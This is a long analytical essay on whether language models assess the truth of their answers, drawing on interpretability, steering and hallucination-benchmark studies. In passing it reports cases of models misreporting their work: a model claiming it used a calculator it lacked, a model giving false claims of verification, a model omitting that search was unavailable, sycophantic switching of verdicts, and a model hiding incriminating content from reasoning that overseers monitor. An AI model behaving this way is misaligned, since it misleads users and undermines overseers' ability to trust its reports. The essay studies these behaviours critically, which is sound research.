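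1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default when a name appears, strengthen them.
3. A familiar name activates features for known people and known answers, and these suppress the other two groups.
4. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, features related to sport can determine the reply.

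"Batkin" does not trigger the third step, so the default stays in place. This default is specific to the assistant that post-training produced. When the researchers gave the same model an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport, outside any conversation, it continued with "Pickleball".

To test this account, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

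The mechanism can also fail. The model declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, but when asked for one by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining, even though it could not recall any of his papers, so it produced a plausible title from his field. Suppressing the known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline.

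Some results did not fit this explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the activity they replaced. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Still, the two studies reached similar conclusions using different models and tools, which makes those conclusions more credible than if they rested on one study.

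### Whether recognising a name is assessing a claim

These signals act early and affect the output, but they respond to names, which are neither true nor false. When "Michael Jordan" activates the features for familiar people, the model has not yet produced a claim about him to assess. The features would presumably be active whether the model was going to answer "Basketball" or "Chess".

One could argue that the signal assesses answers indirectly. Suppose a model would answer 40 of 50 questions about familiar names correctly, but only 5 of 50 about unfamiliar names. If it answers everything, 45 per cent of its answers are true. If it declines whenever the name is unfamiliar, 80 per cent are. True answers then get through at a higher rate than false ones, which meets the minimal requirement for a check discussed in connection with Fisher's guardrails.

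However, the signal lets through the 10 false answers about familiar names as easily as the 40 true ones, because it sorts questions and treats all answers to the same question alike. It may prevent a bad guess about Michael Batkin, whose name is unfamiliar to the model. But when it allows an answer about Karpathy, it does so because his name is familiar, which doesn't show whether the answer is true.

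Fisher's definition requires that the content itself be assessed, so she could accept all of these results. But she would have to concede that something in the model affects whether it answers at all, which her outline of next-word prediction doesn't mention. Her definition implies that a model that declines to answer about Batkin has not bullshitted, while one that names the wrong paper for Karpathy has, and the name signal made it more likely to do so.

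The model's error about Karpathy looks much like the one Reder and Ritter produced in people by putting familiar numbers into new problems. Familiarity seems to determine whether the geography teacher and the model answer, while something else supplies the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal more specific to the question being asked. They took the model's activity just before it began its reply, kept only the cases in which it went on to answer, and searched for latents that differed between right and wrong answers. In an earlier 2B Gemma model, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same latent is active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It seems to reflect real uncertainty before the model answers. But the data include only questions the model went on to answer, so when the signal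 was high before a wrong answer, it did not prevent the error.

### Steering towards the truth

If a truth direction controlled a model's answers, steering the model along it should make the answers more accurate. Ying and colleagues tested this with the directions they had found in Llama. Steering along directions specific to one subject increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction, which detected truth better across subjects, made performance slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that models encode a general truth direction that may play no part in producing true answers.

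*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a plausible reason for such results. Steering along a refusal direction at the start of the reply changed whether the models declined, but steering along a direction for correctness had no comparable effect. It changed a few answers, mostly to the same handful of borderline questions, and about equally in both directions, as one would expect from a disturbance that carried no information about truth.

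The paper points out that a model can always begin a refusal, so a single direction can switch refusal on. A correct answer requires the specific fact, and a direction that means "true" cannot by itself supply the name of the mayor in 1931, though it might affect which of two names the model produces if it was already close to producing both. This helps explain why interventions succeed much more often at changing whether a model declines to answer than at improving its accuracy. The failures to improve accuracy also don't rule out a signal that favours true answers over false ones among the candidates, because such a signal could not create a true answer where none was available.

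Some results give more support to the idea that truth signals have a causal role. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) added a truth direction to the activity of three small open models from the Pythia family. The output changed on 60 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 30 per cent in the middle one and 20 per cent in the largest, and the paper reports that every change was an improvement. It interprets the decline as larger models having less to correct. But the added direction had a fixed strength, and larger models might simply be harder to influence. The interventions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, mentioned earlier, also support a causal role in large models.

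Even for names, a signal that distinguishes invented from real may not control whether a model declines to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) calculated the average difference in a model's activity between invented names and real ones. This difference separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but steering the model along it made the model decline less and invent more. The paper explains that the difference had captured how the prompts were built rather than what makes the model decline. Steering along a direction that the researchers picked by hand cut fabrication on 100 invented names from about 70 to about 40 per cent, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real names.

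In the same experiments, amplifying an autoencoder latent by up to 50 times did not make the model decline more often, which seems inconsistent with the almost universal refusals in Gemma 2 2B. The models or the choice of latent may account for the difference. The mechanism in Gemma or Claude may not work the same way in every model.

A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, similarly finds that Llama 3.1 8B has separate representations of whether a question has an answer and of the model's tendency to abstain. The post compares this to the theological idea of vincible ignorance, in which a person does wrong while aware of what is right. This comparison assumes that the model is aware of what it disregards, which is not obvious if it never connects the two representations.

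The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation so far. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering a model along one direction in an empty conversation made it more inclined to answer "yes" to every factual question. After a long exchange about chakras, steering along the same direction made it more inclined to answer as if none of the claims were factual. The direction was not strictly a truth signal, because it favoured "yes" whether or not "yes" was correct. Even so, the reversal suggests that a probe calibrated on short prompts may be unreliable in long conversations.

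### Representations that supply the answer

Some experiments intervene on the content of an answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the model's activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They could then see which words the activity made more likely at a given moment, even if the model never output them.

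One of their prompts asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" does not appear in the prompt or the answer, but the direction for "spider" was active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's most probable answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new direction 70 per cent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent on Haiku 4.5.

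An internal representation can therefore control a factual answer before the answer appears, but this one represents an animal rather than the truth of a claim. If a later layer compared the answer with the question, it might have detected a mismatch, since ants do not spin webs, but in most trials nothing restored the correct number. This is only weak evidence against such a check, because the researchers swapped the representation at every position in the text, so any check that relied on it would also have used the representation of an ant.

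Gurnee and colleagues also completely suppressed the most active of these directions. Sonnet 4.5 could then answer almost no two-step questions. Its score hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer itself. Recognising a correct option and producing a correct answer seem to rely on partly different processes, which fits what Gekhman and colleagues found in the Volvo example.

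In the earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers traced the model's answer for the square root of 0.64 to a computation of the root of 64. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. They described this as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. When the prompt suggested a result, the model worked backwards from that result to an intermediate figure that would lead to it.

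The researchers note that their method might have missed some of the computation. If their analysis is right, the same model gave one answer that depended on the facts and another that depended only on what would look right. Both answers came with written steps, and the user would have been unable to tell them apart, but the activity inside the model differed.

### When a signal would amount to a belief

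Whether any of these signals is a belief depends on what a belief requires. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction purely by what it encodes and discuss separately whether it should also have to affect behaviour. For catching lies, encoding may be enough, because a smoke detector is useful even if it has no influence on the fire. It is not enough to show that the model assesses its answers. The studies suggest four requirements for a representation that could do that work:

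- **Accuracy.** It should distinguish true claims from false ones, including cases such as the brain myth, where the popular claim is false.
- **Coherence.** It should fit with the model's representations of related claims. Gekhman and colleagues note that a model which knows that Paris is the capital of France should perhaps also know that Paris is in France, something their own measure leaves out. It should also change sides when someone adds "not".
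- **Stability.** It should work across subjects and conversations, and not reverse after a long exchange about chakras.
- **Use.** Changing it should change what the model outputs, in the way that a change of belief would.

The truth probes do well on accuracy within the subjects they were built for, and one probe trained on many subjects partly meets the test of stability. They do worst on the test of use, which is whether the model relies on the signal when it answers. Models do use the name signals, but those signals do not distinguish a true claim about Michael Jordan from a false one, so the tests of accuracy and coherence hardly apply to them.

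The representations in Claude come closer to beliefs in how the model uses them. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with that for "China", prompts about the country's capital, language and continent could all yield the Chinese answers. A person's belief can affect many expectations in the same way. Someone who comes to believe she is in China will revise her expectations about both the language and the currency. But the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials across all the categories the researchers tried, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It also changed which country the model was dealing with, whereas a belief about France would concern whether something is true of it.

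These requirements may be stricter than Fisher's claim needs. A signal could assess an answer without being part of anything as complex as a belief, as long as it concerned that answer and could have stopped the model from giving it. Researchers would have to find a signal that arises before the model has selected "Paris", responds to the claim that Paris is the capital and not just to the familiar name, and makes "Lyon" more likely when reversed. The subject-specific directions in Llama are the closest candidates, since steering along them shifted confidence towards correct answers.

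Most of the evidence comes from asking short questions about people, places and products to open models with 2 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. The Claude studies used commercial models, but they relied on tools that the researchers call incomplete. None of these experiments tested a model with a search engine, in which a signal for an unfamiliar name might trigger a search instead of an apology.

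## How models behave when they do not know, and when they can check

Experiments on a model's internal activity require access to its weights, but anyone can ask a model questions and count how many it gets right, gets wrong or declines. If Fisher's claim is right and nothing in a model assesses its answers, the model should name the mayor of a small town in 1931 as readily as it names the capital of France, and only its accuracy should differ. A model that answers the easy question and declines the obscure one must be responding to some difference between them.

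A model may assess truth even if it answers every question. It may contain a signal of doubt but guess anyway, because grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing.

### Short questions with one answer

In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each question must be hard for leading models and have a single answer that is supported by evidence and does not change over time. Examples include on what date the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born and which famous drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004 (Travis Barker).

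Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions in SimpleQA, including 119 about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred those that three older models had all answered wrongly, so error rates on this test don't show how often models err in everyday use.

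Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model asked to name Barack Obama's children replies "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure", the response is graded correct because it commits to the right names. A hedged reply that commits to a wrong name is incorrect. Replying "I don't know" or listing candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted.

Eight of the 13 models in the 2025 results attempted at least 94 per cent of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first, attempted 98.9 per cent and got 56 per cent of those right. This is what one would expect if nothing assessed the answers. But Claude Opus 4, which also produces its answers by predicting tokens, attempted only 35.5 per cent, so token prediction alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model declines to answer.

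The table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 questions. The last column is correct answers minus wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 102 | 320 | 578 | 14.4 | −218 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 102 | 738 | 160 | 11.1 | −636 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 | 28.3 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 278 | 691 | 31 | 28.2 | −413 |

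GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would tie in a ranking by accuracy, but Gemini would give users more than twice as many false answers.

The benchmark's main score, F1, is almost the same for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Flash gives four times as many wrong answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets c right, this simplifies to 2c/(A + N). Answering one more question raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above c/(A + N), which is half the current score. Opus 4 scores 28.3, so guessing would raise its expected score whenever the guess had a better than 14 per cent chance of being right.

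Some wrong answers may concern facts that the model never saw in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a newer set of 2,104 questions, and its builders confirmed that every answer appears in Wikipedia, which is available for pretraining. Wrong answers to these questions are therefore more likely to come from a failure of recall than from a gap in the training text.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

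*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that explicitly discourages guessing. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program wrote them from authoritative sources and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. Models have no search tool, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

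With c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions that the model answered correctly. In November 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81 per cent. It had answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the other 61 per cent, or about 49 per cent of the whole test.

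Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in that first round, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy. On its 3,000 questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Because most models score lower on this version than on the original, the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the scores show.

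We can also estimate from the published figures how each model reached its score. Carbon scored 0.54 with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, so its accuracy A satisfies A − 0.11(1 − A) = 0.54, which makes A about 0.59. The table gives approximate percentages of all questions, calculated this way. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
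|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

Carbon was right about 93 per cent of the time when it gave a full answer. If it had declined questions at random, it would presumably have got about 93 per cent right by answering the whole test, but the highest accuracy of any model is Fable's 68 per cent. Carbon must therefore mostly be declining questions it would have got wrong. On these figures, the prediction that models answer obscure questions as readily as easy ones is false for Carbon.

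Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, but that confuses net score with hallucination rate. Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent. Since Argon is not among the top three on net score, its accuracy can be at most about 48 per cent, so it must have declined, or only partly answered, at least half the questions. Artificial Analysis reports that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier version of the benchmark, at 1 per cent. A model that small probably declined nearly every question.

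Other leading models still guessed freely in 2026. A personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes the benchmark's hallucination rates from June: 28 per cent for the openly released GLM-5.2, 36 for Claude Opus 4.8, 86 for GPT-5.5 and 94 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each rate covers only the questions that the model lacked the answer to, and these differ between models, so the rates don't show that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2, as the post infers. DeepSeek's rate does mean that its model hardly ever declined to answer when it lacked the answer.

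These rankings go out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that four companies released between 9 and 18 November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The incentive to guess has also weakened but remains. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 per cent. A model that declined every question would get full marks for avoiding hallucination but none for accuracy.

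### What developers report

Anthropic uses a similar score on 100Q-Hard, its own test of difficult questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1 per cent of the questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9 per cent. It got the remaining 27 per cent wrong, for a net score of about 33. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41 per cent right.

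OpenAI tests factuality on real conversations in which users of earlier models flagged an error. It counts how often a new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated far fewer of the flagged ones.

In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an earlier system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this kind of test should give any new model a small advantage. Suppose two models each make errors in 10 per cent of conversations, but not the same ones. If the test uses conversations that users flagged because the first model failed, the second will fail in only about 10 per cent of them and look much better, although it is no better overall. The objection applies to Astra to the extent that the flagged conversations came from the model it was compared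 with.

Newer versions of a model can also be less accurate. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its answers to a set of health questions were about 12 per cent shorter. Reducing flattery evidently did not improve accuracy, and users could not have told from the tone that the answers had become less reliable.

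The newest language models almost never cite sources that don't exist, according to an analysis reported by Nature and described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Hicks and his co-authors had treated invented references as typical of the technology in 2024. The analysis, published in a blog post without peer review, repeated tests of 50 published quirks on 20 models from mid-2024 to late 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University cautioned that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

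### Questions about things that never happened

Fisher's prompt about the time John Major fell in a pond poses a different problem, because it assumes that he did. A model might decline to guess an obscure date but still supply details of an event that the user has presupposed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 treats factual questions and false premises as separate tests. By Anthropic's measure, the later Claude Opus 4.7 pushed back on false premises 77.2 per cent of the time.

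Rejecting false premises often is good only if the model also accepts true ones. Neil Kinnock, a British politician of the same period, did fall over on Brighton beach in front of photographers in 1983. A model that rejected every story about a politician falling over would correctly reject the one about Major, but it would also reject the true one about Kinnock. A model that rejected 77 of 100 false stories and 5 of 100 true but obscure ones would be distinguishing between them quite well, whereas one that rejected 77 of each would only be sceptical of unfamiliar stories.

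Models sometimes reject true premises. Haas and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model was asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. It replied that it had found no such player in "the major soccer databases I have access to". The reference answer is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo. Haas and colleagues intend the benchmark for models without search, so the model had presumably consulted no databases.

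Another example is the question of how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*. The reference answer is seven, but the model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number. Haas and colleagues revised the grading instructions so that evasive replies would more consistently count as not attempted. Yet unlike "I don't know", the model's reply makes a claim about the series, apparently a false one, and that claim can be unassessed in the same way as ChatGPT's denial of John Major's fall. Benchmarks that grade both kinds of reply as not attempted will therefore count some unassessed claims as abstentions.

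### Whether the user's opinion changes the verdict

Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, tested whether a model's verdict on a statement depends on what the user claims to know. They took 2,000 evidence-supported statements from an existing fact-checking collection. In one prompt, the user claims to know that the statement is correct, and in another, that it is incorrect. The model must briefly explain its thinking, agree or disagree, and give its confidence from 0 to 100. A third, neutral prompt, in which the user says they do not know, serves as the baseline.

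The main measure is the share of statements on which the model gives the same verdict in the first two prompts.

| Verdict when the user calls it correct | Verdict when the user calls it incorrect | How the test counts it |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Consistent, and right |
| False | False | Consistent, but wrong |
| True | False | Switched, following the user |
| False | True | Switched, opposing the user |

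Most of the seven models, all from 2024 and 2025, followed the user to some extent. The accuracy of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, rose by over 35 per cent when the user called the statement correct and fell by nearly 30 per cent when the user called it incorrect. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was also about 68 percentage points larger when the user was wrong than when the user was right, most likely because it stayed confident when it adopted the user's error. The difference was about 15 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

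Surprisingly, most of the models were more consistent about statements they had misjudged in the neutral prompt than about those they had judged correctly. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know less are more certain. A simpler explanation may be that their measure compares only the two prompts in which the user takes a side. A model that calls a statement false in the neutral prompt but true in both of the others counts as consistent, even though it changed its verdict. Such changes do occur, since Claude 3.5 Haiku was more accurate in both of those prompts than in the neutral one. Also, every statement in the test is true, so a model that called everything true would get a perfect score.

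It can be reasonable to give way, as when a geography teacher who only half remembers a date defers to a colleague who says she knows it. If models gave way for the same reason, they would hold firm more often on statements they were more confident about to begin with. o3-mini did so. Its average confidence in the neutral prompt was about 89 per cent for statements on which it later held firm and 71 per cent for those on which it switched. GPT-4o-mini was, on average, slightly more confident about the statements on which it switched.

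When a model does switch its verdict, what the user said helped to determine the new one. The model may still have assessed the statement internally, which is what the probes for sycophantic lies were meant to detect, but that assessment did not control the answer. The problem may not be diminishing in newer models. In the retests that UA.News describes, the tendency to approve of users' preferences was one of the few traits that had grown stronger, though approving of a preference is different from agreeing with a factual claim.

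### Searching for the answer

Search helps most with obscure questions. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, while the best model without tools got 55 per cent right. The benchmark's questions suit a search engine unusually well, because each has one short answer that appears on at least one web page.

Search helps less in ordinary use. By OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, an older model, search roughly halved the share of responses containing incorrect information, from 10.9 to 5.8 per cent. Errors can remain because a long response contains many claims, and the model may look up only some of them.

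A model may retrieve a document without basing its answer on it. The small Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained still gave many false answers when it had retrieved documents, though it gave far fewer when training had not penalized abstention.

To find out whether a cited page supports an answer, someone has to compare the two claim by claim. An old page can support a false answer, as it did when the model replied "Bonn", and a true answer may be missing from the page cited for it. A user who sees a link beside "Berlin" may assume that the system found the answer there, but the model might have produced the name first and attached a page about Germany afterwards. In a separate test of legal work, Artificial Analysis compares each document that a model drafts with the source documents, and gives no credit for a draft with a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other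 requirement.

A system with a search tool also has to use it when needed. Jackson and colleagues argue that badly calibrated models use tools unnecessarily and fail to use them when they should. They suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16 per cent of their questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, may suit products with search, because a model that tends to detect when it lacks an answer can search for one.

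OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a related test, on programming tasks chosen to tempt the models into misreporting their work, Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra, including false claims that it had verified something. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

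These failures matter to Fisher's argument because her remedies work only if the check takes place. A product that usually searches can still answer a question without searching, and its user may trust that answer more because the product has searched on other occasions.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering clearly helps models with tasks that take several steps, such as counting the letters in a word. It is less clear that it helps them recall a fact, such as who was mayor of a town in 1931. On SimpleQA Verified, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 51.6 per cent of the questions right, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, got 39.8 per cent. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Both attempted 99.3 per cent of the questions, so o3's reasoning hardly ever led it to decline to answer.

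Comparing one model at two settings is more informative. In the current AA-Omniscience results, Claude Fable 5.1 is 68 per cent accurate at its maximum effort and 67 per cent at the setting below. Extra reasoning at that level adds almost nothing to recall, but the comparison does not show how much the first few hundred words of reasoning contribute. OpenAI's results suggest that they contribute something. Astra's advantage over Sol in factual accuracy was largest at very low reasoning settings, possibly because longer reasoning let Sol catch some of the errors that Astra no longer made.

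The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to whether the model checked anything. An arrowtsx.dev post describes a test in which two models were given a programming task with requirements that could not all be met. DeepSeek V4 Pro generated about 7,700 tokens of reasoning over nearly four minutes, then produced code as though the task were possible. GLM-5.2 used 799 tokens and pointed out that a literal reading of the request would be unsound. One trial of each model is too few to show how either generally behaves, but it shows that a model can reason at length without addressing whether the task is possible.

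A model can also use reasoning to justify an answer that something else has already determined, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a result suggested in the prompt. AssertBench suggests the same, though less strongly. Its prompt asks for the explanation before the verdict, and o3-mini also reasons before it writes anything, yet o3-mini's verdicts shifted substantially towards the user's opinion. If the explanations had been independent checks, they should have prevented more of this shift.

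A model that really checked its answers would sometimes abandon its first candidate, and would do so more often when that candidate was wrong. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. If its reasoning corrects 20 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 2 of the 60 right ones, accuracy rises to 78 per cent. If its reasoning instead changes a few right answers and a few wrong ones, accuracy stays near 60 per cent, though the text may contain just as many expressions of doubt.

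Such traces may be getting harder to find in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's concern is detecting sabotage, but the finding is also a reason to be cautious about treating a written "let me double-check" as evidence that the model checked.

### Asking the same question several times

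A system can also compare a model's answer with other answers from the same model. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method based on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together.
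3. Estimate the probability pⱼ of each group and calculate H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

If ten answers are all Paris, even in different wording, they form one group with a probability of 1, and H is zero. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each group had a probability of 1/3, and H was ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three samples. A product could decline to answer whenever H is above a threshold. This method needs no answer key, but the model has to generate several answers for each one the user sees.

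Semantic entropy probes, a later method also from 2024, try to avoid that extra computation by estimating the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer. Kalai and colleagues tried having the model answer twice, which is a version of the original method that takes less computation. It loses some accuracy because the two answers sometimes disagree when the first was right.

All these methods detect answers that vary, so they miss errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains may repeat it in every sample, giving an entropy of zero. Gemma's wrong answer about the Volvo B58, "BMW", had a probability of about 0.76. Two samples would therefore both be "BMW" in about 58 per cent of trials, and the answer-twice precaution would miss the error in those cases.

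Checking a model's answer by sampling several responses resembles Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Sampling is somewhat better, because copies of a newspaper always agree, while a model's samples tend to disagree when it has little information to draw on. That disagreement can count against an answer and stop it from reaching the user, which the bare generation loop does not do. But agreement among samples is evidence about the model, and it is evidence that the answer is true only if the model is usually right when it is consistent.

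### Declining by type of question

Gemini 4 Carbon's results rule out the possibility that the model declines questions at random, but they don't show that it assesses each answer. Training could instead teach a model to decline certain types of question, such as those about local officials, birthdays or page numbers, because it usually gets them wrong.

Such a rule would act much like the signal for unfamiliar names. It would raise the share of true answers, and the results would suggest that the model can tell what it knows. But the rule would let through every error on the permitted types of question and block every correct answer about a mayor.

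Researchers could detect such a rule by comparing questions of the same type. They would first make the model answer every question about mayors, to see which it gets right, and then ask again with the option to decline. A model with a signal specific to each question would decline more of the questions it had got wrong, while a model following the rule would decline both groups at the same rate. AA-Omniscience divides its questions into 42 topics, which helps, but a topic such as law contains many types of question. A model might know the famous cases and decline the obscure ones only because their names are unfamiliar.

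Even success within a type would show only that the model distinguishes between questions, but Fisher's claim is about the content of the answer. To test that claim, researchers could keep the question the same and vary the proposed answer, asking the model in one conversation whether Henri Morel was mayor in 1931 and in another whether Louis Garnier was. If it accepted the correct name and rejected the wrong one across many such pairs, something in it would be responding to the particular claim. AssertBench's neutral prompt has the right form for this, but the test would also need false statements.

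Even that result would not show that the model applies the same judgement to a name it is about to produce, and Gemma's probe results already suggest that it may not.

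## Whether the defect lies in the answer or in the process

Suppose researchers established that a model gave the name "Henri Morel" without first assessing whether it was correct, and the town's records then showed that Morel was mayor in 1931. Fisher would still fault the model, even though the user got the right name. Whether she should depends partly on an older disagreement between Frankfurt and G. A. Cohen.

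### Cohen's reply to Frankfurt

Cohen's *Deeper into Bullshit* starts from two meanings the Oxford English Dictionary gives for the noun "bullshit": "nonsense, rubbish" and "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Only a speaker or writer can be insincere, so bullshit in the second sense depends on their state of mind, while nonsense is the same whoever utters it and why. Cohen thinks Frankfurt analysed the insincere kind and wrongly took it to be the only important one. He had planned to refute Frankfurt with examples from academic writing, but decided they were describing different things.

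People call someone a liar because he aims to say something false, but there would be falsehoods even without liars. A misinformed liar may tell the truth by accident, and an honest person may say something false by mistake. Cohen allows that someone trying to produce bullshit may likewise say something sensible, and that a lover of truth may read some bullshit, believe it and repeat it. A true statement is not bullshit in Cohen's sense, even if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true.

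A chatbot's typical errors lack the defect that interests Cohen most, which he calls unclarifiable unclarity. A text has this defect when it is so obscure that any clear version is no longer recognisable as the same claim. One sign is that adding "not" to the text leaves it equally plausible. "Lyon is the capital of France" is clear by this test, because anyone who knows France will reject it and accept its negation. An invented reference is just as clear. Cohen mentions other defects, such as arguments that are grossly insensitive to evidence and speculation that nobody could ever check, but he doesn't develop them.

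Fisher also distinguishes the act of bullshitting from bullshit itself, and she studies the act. She leaves open whether the act always produces bullshit, and notes that Hicks, Humphries and Slater seem to assume that it does. Unlike them, she can therefore hold that a model bullshits when it answers "Paris" without checking it, and still agree that nothing is wrong with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris".

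### The case for judging outputs

Wyatt sets out three reasons that Gunkel and Coghlan give for judging chatbots by the flaws in what they produce.

Gunkel and Coghlan give three reasons for locating the defect in the answer rather than in the process. First, developers have tuned some models to be correct. If these models track the truth to some degree, complete indifference to truth cannot explain why some of their answers are still bullshit, but flaws in the answers can. The flaws they list are falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, "damning shallowness" and pseudo-profundity. Second, a critic can point out such flaws without attributing any attitude to the model. Third, only some answers have these flaws, so the charge of bullshit no longer applies to everything a model produces.

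Wyatt supports the third reason with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five articles from the past ten years on deflationary theories of truth, which hold roughly that calling a sentence true adds little or nothing to asserting it. ChatGPT lists five articles, none of which exists. In the other, he asks Claude to judge a draft of his as a hard-headed referee for the journal *Mind* would. The report identifies significant flaws he had missed, and he improves the article. Hicks and his co-authors would have to call both replies bullshit, which is hard to accept about the second.

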